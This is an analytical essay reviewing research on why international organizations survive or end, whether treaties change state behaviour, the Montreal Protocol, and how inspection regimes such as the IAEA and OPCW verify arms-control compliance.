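An IO's risk of ending depends partly on its mandate. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that technical and scientific IOs had about a 40 percent lower risk of ending than economic ones. When she excluded successions and mergers, technical and scientific IOs had about half the risk of economic IOs, and security IOs had about 80 percent more. The First World War produced a similar pattern. Of the 47 IOs that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929, including only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The survivors included today's International Telecommunication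 Union and Universal Postal Union, whose useful work rarely touched on anything governments fought over.

IOs with more members also lasted longer. A large membership may bring in more money, and a global IO is still useful to other regions when one is in crisis. But the study counts members at the end of an IO's life, or in 2015 if it survived. Since successful IOs attract members and failing ones lose them, a large membership may partly be a result of an IO's success.

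Of the global IOs, 28 percent ended, compared with 41 percent of regional ones. The regression suggests a far larger gap, with European IOs seven times as likely to end as global ones. That figure is doubtful because the regression has a separate term for restricted membership, which nearly duplicates being regional but is linked to a lower chance of ending. When only outright endings are counted, no region differs significantly from the global group.

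Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that a broad remit helps an IO survive because it can shift to other work when one subject loses importance, but her estimates for the range of issues covered do not support this. If anything, IOs with narrow or medium remits had a slightly lower risk than those with broad ones. IOs classed as general-purpose did have a lower risk than economic ones, but the evidence is weak and disappears when only outright endings are counted.

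### Large secretariats and flexible treaties

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) separated death more strictly from replacement and absorption. Of the 150 IOs in their sample, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had been absorbed by another IO. They then tested whether an IO's design features affected each outcome except absorption, which had too few cases.

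The size of the secretariat made the clearest difference to the risk of death. Since 1945, IOs with more than 50 staff have had about a 90 percent lower risk than smaller ones, with a margin of error from roughly 40 to 98 percent. Only four large IOs in the sample died: the League of Nations after a world war, the Rhineland Commission after German rearmament, the Soviet bloc's economic organization Comecon after the collapse of communism, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which worked on computing policy and lost out to UNESCO in a rapidly changing field.

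Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff could keep an IO alive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks or looking for other supporters. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for example, the agency lobbied other governments to give more.

The size of the effect is less certain than the margin of error implies. Exact staff numbers were missing for 50 of the IOs, most often defunct ones, and the researchers coded an IO as small if they found descriptions of it but no sign of a sizable staff. That could make defunct IOs look smaller than they were. The researchers also made sure the sample included six prominent IOs, such as the UN and the IMF, all of which had survived. States also presumably give large staffs to the IOs they most want to keep.

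IOs whose treaties allowed withdrawal or amendment were no less likely to die than others, although Koremenos and colleagues, among others, had argued that exit clauses and room for renegotiation help an agreement survive shocks. IOs with loosely worded mandates had a lower estimated risk, but the result falls just short of statistical significance. Majority voting was the exception among these flexible features. IOs that used it were more likely to die than others in their first ten years or so, and less likely afterwards. This may be because stable majorities take time to form, but only 12 IOs with majority voting died, so any explanation is tentative.

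Replacement follows a different pattern. States were less likely to replace IOs with strong institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes, and more likely to replace IOs whose members' votes at the UN had diverged. Staff size made no clear difference. States that can no longer agree inside one IO may find it easier to start another than to amend its treaty.

### What happens to the work

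Major IOs seldom die. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that 10 percent of major IOs had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. They classed an IO as major if it had a large membership, a substantial staff or strong institutions.

When a major IO closes, another body usually takes over at least part of its work. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traced the functions, staff, buildings and archives of 26 major IOs that had ended. Other institutions fully replaced 9 and took over parts of another 12. States completely dismantled the other 5.

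The successor's treaty often doesn't mention the old IO, which is one reason counts of dead IOs differ. Two of the main data sets differ on the fate of a fifth of the IOs that have ended. One lists the League of Nations as replaced by the UN, for example, and the other lists it as dead. The FAO had a predecessor of this kind, the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, which in effect stopped working in 1939. Governments set up the FAO in the United States during the war and later moved it to Rome.

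These findings concern major international organizations, whose work some governments still wanted. When a small commodity organization closes, its functions may disappear. Even when a successor takes over an organization's functions, the work may be interrupted or done poorly.

### When members leave

States rarely withdraw from IOs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all IOs, with no recent upward trend. According to the political science site Good Authority, states left only 90 organizations, about 17 percent of the total. Governments carry out about one in ten threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave eventually return.

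Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move by states that want an international organization to change and have failed to get their way inside it. States are most likely to leave if their preferences differ from the other members' or if they are losing power and so have reason to press their demands before they get weaker. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and stayed.

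One study finds no sign that states are more likely to leave international organizations (IOs) with strong enforcement. But an earlier study by other researchers found more withdrawals from IOs with greater authority, and a third found no relationship. The evidence therefore offers only limited reassurance to anyone designing a body with real powers.

Whether a withdrawal endangers an international organization (IO) depends on which member leaves. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) is a survival analysis of 532 IOs from 1909 to 2014, extended to 2020. On average, a withdrawal did not raise the risk that the IO would die. Withdrawal by a founding member did raise it, perhaps because the IO lost leadership and legitimacy. Withdrawal by an economically powerful member was associated with a lower risk of death.

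The last result is surprising. The researchers argue that such exits can prompt reform, unite the remaining members or end with the powerful state's return. A simpler possibility is that powerful states mostly belong to, and therefore leave, IOs that were likely to survive anyway. The estimates also depend on few cases. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft of the same study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 130 deaths, only 12 of which followed a withdrawal. In that draft, they found that the risk of death rose when a larger share of members left. They found no strong link in the published version, so the conclusion evidently depends on how the analysis is set up.

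### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN system. It has announced its departure from WHO under both Trump administrations, though President Biden reversed the first announcement in 2021 before it took effect.

A withdrawal list of 66 bodies is unprecedented, but most of them are not formal IOs of the kind that survival studies count. The United States belongs to about 90 formal IOs, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of those on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. They think the State Department and other agencies that value a formal voice in IOs may have resisted leaving more of them.

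The statistical findings give no clear forecast for WHO or UNESCO, because the United States is both a founding member and an economically powerful one. UNESCO's history is more informative, since it has survived two US withdrawals, one from the 1980s to 2003 and the other from 2018 to 2023. The United States returned the second time partly because UNESCO's management and finances had improved, and partly because of American concern about China's influence over global standards.

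Counting exits understates the problem, because an IO that depends on a large member's dues can lose the money years before the member leaves. The United States stopped paying its contributions to UNESCO in 2011, seven years before it left, and the budget crisis began then. Staff can find other donors, as UNESCO's did, but the new money may come with conditions. A study of survival still counts an IO as alive if it closes half its programmes after such a loss.

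### Useless survivors and successful closures

States often keep paying for IOs that achieve nothing, so survival is not a reliable sign of good performance. An international conference on technical standards for railways, set up in 1882, survived the First World War on paper. But France and Germany were fighting for control of it, and it was deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. UNESCO and the FAO are among the lowest-rated institutions in Lall's data, and both have lasted for about eighty years.

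One reason IOs survive is that closing one and building another is expensive. Another is that staff have careers and pensions to protect, as the political economist Susan Strange argued in 1998. A large secretariat may therefore keep an IO alive whether or not it is useful, so the finding on staff size is poor evidence that large secretariats perform better. Members also seldom leave because an IO is ineffective. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that governments gave this reason in only a handful of cases.

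Effective IOs can close too. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, had its own ships, police and courts. It issued binding rules without each member's approval and funded itself with dues from passing ships. Its members considered it indispensable. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it survived the First World War but dissolved in 1939, when the Western powers lost control of the region. Few IOs have had more autonomy or a more independent budget, but neither protected it when the balance of power changed.

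Sometimes an IO closes because states no longer think they need it. Dijkstra and Debre contrast the League of Nations, which members gave up on because they thought it had performed badly, with the International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952 as demand for its work faded. The UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, carried on many of its activities. The data count the League and the International Refugee Organization alike as IOs that ended, regardless of why they closed.

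## Whether treaties change what states do

An IO can survive for decades without changing what its members do. Many IOs exist to administer a treaty, so one test of their value is whether states that join the treaty behave differently as a result. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about why states break their commitments, whether the threat of punishment matters, and how much compliance would have happened without the treaty.

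### Incapacity or temptation

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *On compliance* that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, and following an agreed rule saves them from weighing up every decision afresh. Chayes and Chayes thought no empirical method could establish how well states comply in general, so they regarded both the view that states mostly comply and the view that states cheat whenever it benefits them as assumptions to reason from.

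They blamed most violations on ambiguous wording, on economic or social changes after a country signed, or on a lack of capacity. A government may ban a chemical in good faith but have nobody to inspect the factories. They proposed money and technical help, better procedures for settling disputes, and more openness about what each party is doing. They saw little use for punishment. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that trying to write sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time". Sanctions are costly to impose, work mainly against weak countries, and can set off a cycle of retaliation.

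In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but disputed that this made enforcement unnecessary. They compared that inference to one made by a school board member who favors spending cuts. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a rival district that has kept its music funding. She hears similarly few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break.

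This argument depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two states value next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's. Under a shallow treaty, each gains 4 a year while both comply, and could gain an extra 6 by cheating for one year. If the other state then suspends the treaty for two years, the cheater loses 4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.95², or about 7.4, which is more than it gained by cheating. Under a deeper treaty, each gains 10 a year while both comply, but could gain an extra 60 by cheating. The cheater would lose only 18.5 from a two-year suspension, so the suspension would have to last eight years to outweigh the gain. If the extra gain from cheating were more than 190, even ending the treaty permanently would not deter it.

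The example assumes that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as a treaty gets deeper. Downs and colleagues found this in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of a two-period trade war can sustain a 5 percent cut, but no threat in the model can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The punishment only has to make the cheating state lose more than it gained, whether or not that loss matches the harm to the victim. Other states can impose it without a central authority.

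### Arms and trade agreements

Strongly enforced treaties were too rare for Downs and colleagues to test this by comparing them with weakly enforced ones, so they looked at whether weakly enforced treaties required much. Many arms control agreements required little. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

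Later agreements fit the theory of Downs and colleagues less well. The START treaty cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 percent with no formal means of enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that the treaty was as deep as it looked, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building missiles had collapsed. They may be right, but with this reasoning they set aside one of the cases their theory has most trouble explaining.

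Trade and European integration offer better evidence that deeper commitments come with stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government could veto a ruling against it, and members used authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, where a ruling stood unless every member rejected it. European governments strengthened their common court as they integrated further. Depth and enforcement grew together in both cases, but governments may have chosen both because they had come to want more cooperation.

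The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, provides the clearest evidence against the capacity explanation. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Technical assistance would not have helped, since these navies knew how to build smaller ships. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about. Better verification would have helped with detection but would not have removed the political obstacles to a response.

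### Signing up after the change

The IMF offers an unusually good way to measure a treaty's effect. Under Article VIII of its founding treaty, members may accept a duty to let people buy foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as paying for imports. They choose when to accept it and cannot formally withdraw. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the duty restricted such payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, and the others in 76 percent. In a 2000 article, Beth Simmons controlled for economic conditions and other measured differences and still found that accepting the duty made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

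Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the change came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. Once she accounted for economic conditions, countries in those last four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. IMF staff usually pressed a government to remove its restrictions first and urged it to sign afterwards.

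Her concern was that something unmeasured, such as a government's enthusiasm for open markets, might lead it both to sign and to lift restrictions. She represented the two decisions with linked equations:

a state signs if wγ + μ > 0

a state restricts payments if xβ + ε > 0

Here w and x are measured traits, γ and β are their weights, and μ and ε stand for everything unmeasured. If governments with a high μ tend to have a low ε, the treaty's estimated effect in an ordinary regression includes the effect of their enthusiasm. Von Stein estimated the restriction equation separately for signatories and non-signatories, and put the correlation between μ and ε among signatories at –0.53. After she allowed for this correlation, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect after that.

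Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and keep them complying when conditions change. Governments may even comply early because of the treaty, as they prepare for a commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

Simmons and Hopkins also objected that one variable in von Stein's model identified the years after a country signed, which made signing almost perfectly predictable and the estimates unreliable. Hidden selection also explained less of the gap between the two studies than she had claimed. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model assuming no hidden selection, the estimated effect rose only from 10 to 14 points in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 13 to 16 in the second. Most of the gap came from technical choices, especially how each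 study allowed for the time since a country last had restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched each new signatory with a country that had not signed but had similar restrictions, wealth, trade policies and other traits over the previous four years. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points.

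Matching reduces the dependence on technical choices but cannot remove unmeasured differences. It can also leave an unrepresentative set of signatories. In one matched sample reported in detail, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before signing, far more than among signatories generally. Since the IMF seldom let a country sign while it kept restrictions, these countries had to lift them around the time they signed, whether or not the legal duty had any force. The sharp drop in restrictions is therefore weak evidence that the treaty later kept them from reimposing restrictions.

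The exchange did not settle how much Article VIII constrains governments, but it does show that an IO can influence states by setting conditions for entry. Von Stein thought the IMF did more good by encouraging reform and screening applicants than by punishing members that broke the rules. Entry conditions work only if governments want to be admitted.

### The evidence across 53 treaties

A study of one treaty can't show whether treaties usually work. Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years reviewing the statistical evidence and published their findings in 2022. They found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 of the evaluations reported results in enough detail to be combined, and these covered 53 treaties.

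Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. In the other five policy areas, the pooled effect could not be distinguished from zero. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties behind each estimate and how many of them included enforcement, which the review defined as sanctions for breaking the rules.

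| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | Not significant |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 in all | 0 | Not significant in any of the four |

The review tested four design features in the 33 treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only one associated with better results. The other three, which made no measurable difference, were procedures for complaints, oversight (arrangements for monitoring the parties) and transparency (rules on sharing information). Trade and finance treaties worked about equally well with or without enforcement, as Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

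Treaties negotiated among a few countries also appeared to do better than those negotiated among many. This may be because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it, or because small groups tend to consist of states that already agree.

Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing. They found much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, when a state formally accepts the treaty, and none when they measured from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may change governments more than the law itself does. The same pattern would appear if governments signed after deciding to change course, as many did with Article VIII. A study that measures from ratification would then count part of the change as having come before the treaty.

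### How far to trust the averages

These results cover outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so to combine them Hoffman and colleagues converted each one to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that raises trade by 2 percent with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2, and so does one that cuts emissions by 20 percent with a standard error of 10. The pooled figure is therefore a poor measure of how large the benefits are. It also favors subjects with plentiful data, such as trade, because their effects can be estimated more precisely. This could explain part of trade's advantage.

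Many of the original studies also estimate poorly what would have happened without the treaty. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the review, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them. If so, some of the worst offenders are eager to join, and the bias runs in the opposite direction from the one at the IMF. Closer monitoring can also reveal previously unrecorded abuses. CTV News also lists the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, among the treaties associated with worse outcomes, though it would be surprising if the treaty itself had made wars crueller.

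The finding on enforcement rests on the least evidence. Outside trade and finance, only two treaties provided for enforcement, both environmental. Several studies of these treaties can make the result statistically significant, but the sample is still only two treaties. Anything else they had in common, such as a cheap technical solution, could explain why they did better. States may also have agreed to sanctions only where they already wanted the treaty to work, which would exaggerate the effect of enforcement. The bias could also run the other way, if states reserve sanctions for problems where cheating is most tempting.

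The protocol the researchers published in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by policy area, enforcement and study design, so they did not simply search the data for a feature that happened to work. But planning a comparison in advance doesn't help much when there are so few treaties to compare.

The review's finding of no effect from oversight also calls for caution, because 31 of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had no sanctions for breaking the rules. The review therefore shows little about oversight backed by penalties, the combination Downs and colleagues would expect to work. It also grouped together very different arrangements, such as committees that read governments' own reports and teams that visit factories. The 28 treaties in the last row of the table cover four policy areas, so few concern security. Studies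 of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties examine inspection more directly. The blacklists of the Financial Action Task Force, a body that combats money laundering, show how states can impose penalties without a treaty.

The sample contains few enforced treaties because such treaties are rare. GAO's *International Environment*, a 1999 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that few environmental agreements had enforcement provisions and that the parties did not use those provisions effectively. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, described the usual approach as setting commitments first and leaving enforcement for later. He thought its apparent success was a misleading guide to dealing with global warming.

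### Environmental regimes compared

Two research projects on environmental cooperation reached a more favorable conclusion than Hoffman and colleagues did. Both projects used expert judgment instead of statistical estimates of each treaty's effect. They studied regimes, the rules and procedures that states have built up around a problem. A regime often includes several agreements and a small IO.

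*Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, a 2002 book by Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues, scored 14 regimes both against what would probably have happened without them and against the best solution available. Most did reasonably well by the first standard and poorly by the second. Regimes achieved less when the problem was "malign", which mainly means that states' interests conflicted. Skilled leadership, suitable institutions and a shared scientific understanding could partly make up for this. In 2011 Helmut Breitmeier, Underdal and Oran Young compared this data set with another covering 23 regimes. They concluded that regimes make a difference, and that the reasons include the distribution of power, decision rules, the depth of the rules and how well states understand the problem.

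This approach improves on pooling treaties of every kind because it accounts for the difficulty of the problem. Its weakness is that experts had to estimate what would have happened without each regime. Specialists who have spent years on a regime may overrate its importance, and they usually know the outcome before they judge what caused it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known environmental success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Yet Downs and colleagues listed it among the shallow agreements. They cited early research suggesting that states had mostly agreed to cuts they were already prepared to make, and noted that most reductions came before ratification.

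That judgment fits the original agreement better than the commitments that followed. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved. In 1990 they agreed to end it altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. The early research could not measure the effect of these later commitments.

Several features of the protocol probably contributed, and a single case can't show how much each one mattered.

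- **Trade restrictions.** Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside the protocol. This made it costly to stay out and reduced the incentive for producers to move abroad. Scott Barrett, an economist who had questioned the protocol's benefits in 1994, later treated these restrictions as central to its success.
- **Payments.** Poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 pays the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined only after the richer countries had agreed to the fund.
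- **Substitutes.** A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could profit from selling replacements. Fewer governments therefore faced strong opposition at home.
- **Expert panels.** Scientists and engineers regularly assess the state of the ozone layer and which uses of the chemicals industry can do without. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratification, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus.

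The panels also made the bargaining easier, since governments could learn from industry specialists whether a deadline was practical before they voted on it.

When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the parties combined the remedies of both schools. They supported international funding to help Russia close its CFC factories, as Chayes and Chayes would have advised, and also restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped production a few years late. The aid addressed a real lack of money and the export limits made delay less profitable, so the case doesn't show that either would have worked alone.

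To verify compliance, the protocol relies mainly on governments' reports of their own production and trade. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years even though reported production was close to zero. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists found the violation, which the reporting system had missed, only because the gas drifts across borders and they were already measuring it in the air.

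## Inspection powers in arms control

A secret weapons laboratory is harder to detect from a distance than an illegal CFC factory because it emits much less, so some arms control treaties let an IO send inspectors. Almost every state has joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but these treaties give inspectors very different powers. Some of the weapons are also easier for a government to hide than others, which limits what a comparison of the treaties can prove.

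### How inspection deters

Inspectors deter cheating by making its expected loss larger than its gain. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating and lose C if caught, and the chance of detection is q. Cheating is then worthwhile unless q × C is larger than G. If G is 10 and C is 40, any chance of detection above 25 percent is enough to deter a government that compares gains and losses in this way.

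Random visits can reach that level with a modest staff. Suppose a country has 1,000 relevant sites, 10 of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 100 chosen at random. Each of the 10 has a 90 percent chance of not being visited. The chance that inspectors miss all 10 is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so they have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. The expected loss from cheating is 0.65 × 40 = 26, well above the gain of 10.

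A careful violator can reduce the chance of detection. If all the forbidden work is at one site, the same 100 visits have only a 10 percent chance of finding it. If inspectors recognize only half the violations they come across, the original 65 percent falls to 40. If the sites with violations aren't on the list from which inspectors choose, the chance is zero however many visits they make. Good intelligence raises the chance. If a tip narrows the search to 200 sites that include all 10 with violations, 100 visits will almost certainly find at least one.

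Detection deters cheating only if other states respond to it. If they respond with probability r, the expected loss from cheating becomes q × r × C. When r is one in five, the expected loss in the example falls to 5.2, and a state gains by cheating. Even perfect detection would raise the loss only to 8. When r is zero, inspectors have no deterrent effect, which may be why Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable benefit from oversight in treaties that mostly lacked sanctions. A rival that arms itself in reply also harms the cheater, so the response need not be a formal penalty.

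### Why states refuse inspectors

States rarely agree to arms control of any kind, even though inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to reassure the other side without endangering the state being inspected, and sometimes no arrangement does both.

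In their model, one state may secretly arm, and its rival may respond with force or by arming too. The first state will keep an agreement not to arm only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλW

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and success leaves the state better off by W than if its rival had caught and punished it. The left side is what the state risks. S is the value the two states save by avoiding war or an arms race, and the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ. As before, δ is the weight on the next period.

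The faster a state could arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Suppose δ is 0.95, k is 0.1, S is 4 and W is 10. The rival has to detect at least 14 percent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, and about 61 percent if the chance is 30 percent.

This condition sets the minimum monitoring the rival will accept. The maximum the watched state will accept depends on how much the monitoring would help its rival in a war. Past some point, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

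That last result assumes that enough access makes detection certain and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Both assumptions are reasonable for battleships but much less so for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and have no civilian equivalent.

Their historical cases mostly fit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years in an open yard. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal how depleted its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's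 promise of protection. Outside observers could track the number of ships more reliably than their size, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington treaty.

Negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty found a way to inspect missile production while limiting access to sensitive sites. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to a single production site on each side. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but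 judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases themselves. A government that wants to cheat can also use security as an excuse. Their evidence about motive is strongest for Iraq, because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

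Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces or sites of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. In recorded conversations, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The worry was realistic, since the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

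Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the US government was already working to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to do so. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, visited palaces as well as factories, and had found no active weapons programme by the time the invasion began.

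A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies and keeping everything else secret. The UN teams in Iraq were meant to work this way. An inspectorate's independence from its most powerful member states therefore affects both whether states will let it in and whether they believe its findings.

### Three treaties, three levels of access

| | Nuclear: International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Chemical: Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Biological Weapons Convention |
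|---|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Declared nuclear material and sites, and more where a state accepts an Additional Protocol | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants | None |
| Access to suspected sites | Special inspections, almost never used | Challenge inspections, never used | None, though the Security Council may investigate |
| Staff | About 2,500, including fewer than 300 inspectors | About 500 | Four |
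| Yearly budget | Roughly €150 million in dues for inspection | Roughly €80 million, mostly dues | About $2 million |
| Referral of violations | A board of 35 states, by majority vote, to the Security Council | Its council or conference of members, to the UN | Any member, to the Security Council |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Each government declares what it has, and inspectors verify the declaration using their own measurements, seals and cameras. Until 1991, inspectors rarely looked beyond what governments had declared, although their agreements allowed them to ask for more. At Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, they regularly checked declared fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there.

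The discovery of that programme after the Gulf War led the Agency's members to approve a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on far more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal a few particles of enriched uranium even on a cleaned wall. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

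The protocol is voluntary, however, and a government can stop applying it. Iran did so in 2006 and again in 2021, both times during disputes with Western governments. States may also reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the core group of inspectors working there, including some of the most experienced. These limits matter for advanced AI because proposals for an international body to inspect it often use the IAEA as a model.

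The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched them destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Few inspectorates have a clearer result, although the OPCW was confirming the destruction of weapons that governments had declared and agreed to give up.

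The convention allows challenge inspections to look for weapons that a government doesn't admit to. Any member may demand one at any place in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives. These rules are meant to limit the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, but they also give a violator time to remove evidence.

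No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, could face a demand for an inspection in return, and would strengthen the accused government's position if the inspectors found nothing. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the nerve agent but did not demand an inspection in Russia, which had declared its stockpile destroyed the year before. After almost thirty years without a request, a government might reasonably expect that no member will make one, which would weaken some supporters' argument that the power deters cheating even if nobody uses it.

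Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped remove and destroy. OPCW staff then found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and the government repeatedly amended its declaration. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for another sarin attack. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate later that year.

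In 2018 the OPCW's members got around the Security Council veto by voting 82 to 24, at a conference of all members, to let the organization's own staff identify who had carried out attacks in Syria. The investigators attributed several attacks to the government, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Majority voting let the members act when the Security Council could not, but the penalty was mild. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to chemical weapons, several times the number Syria had declared. The estimate drew on outside researchers and members' intelligence.

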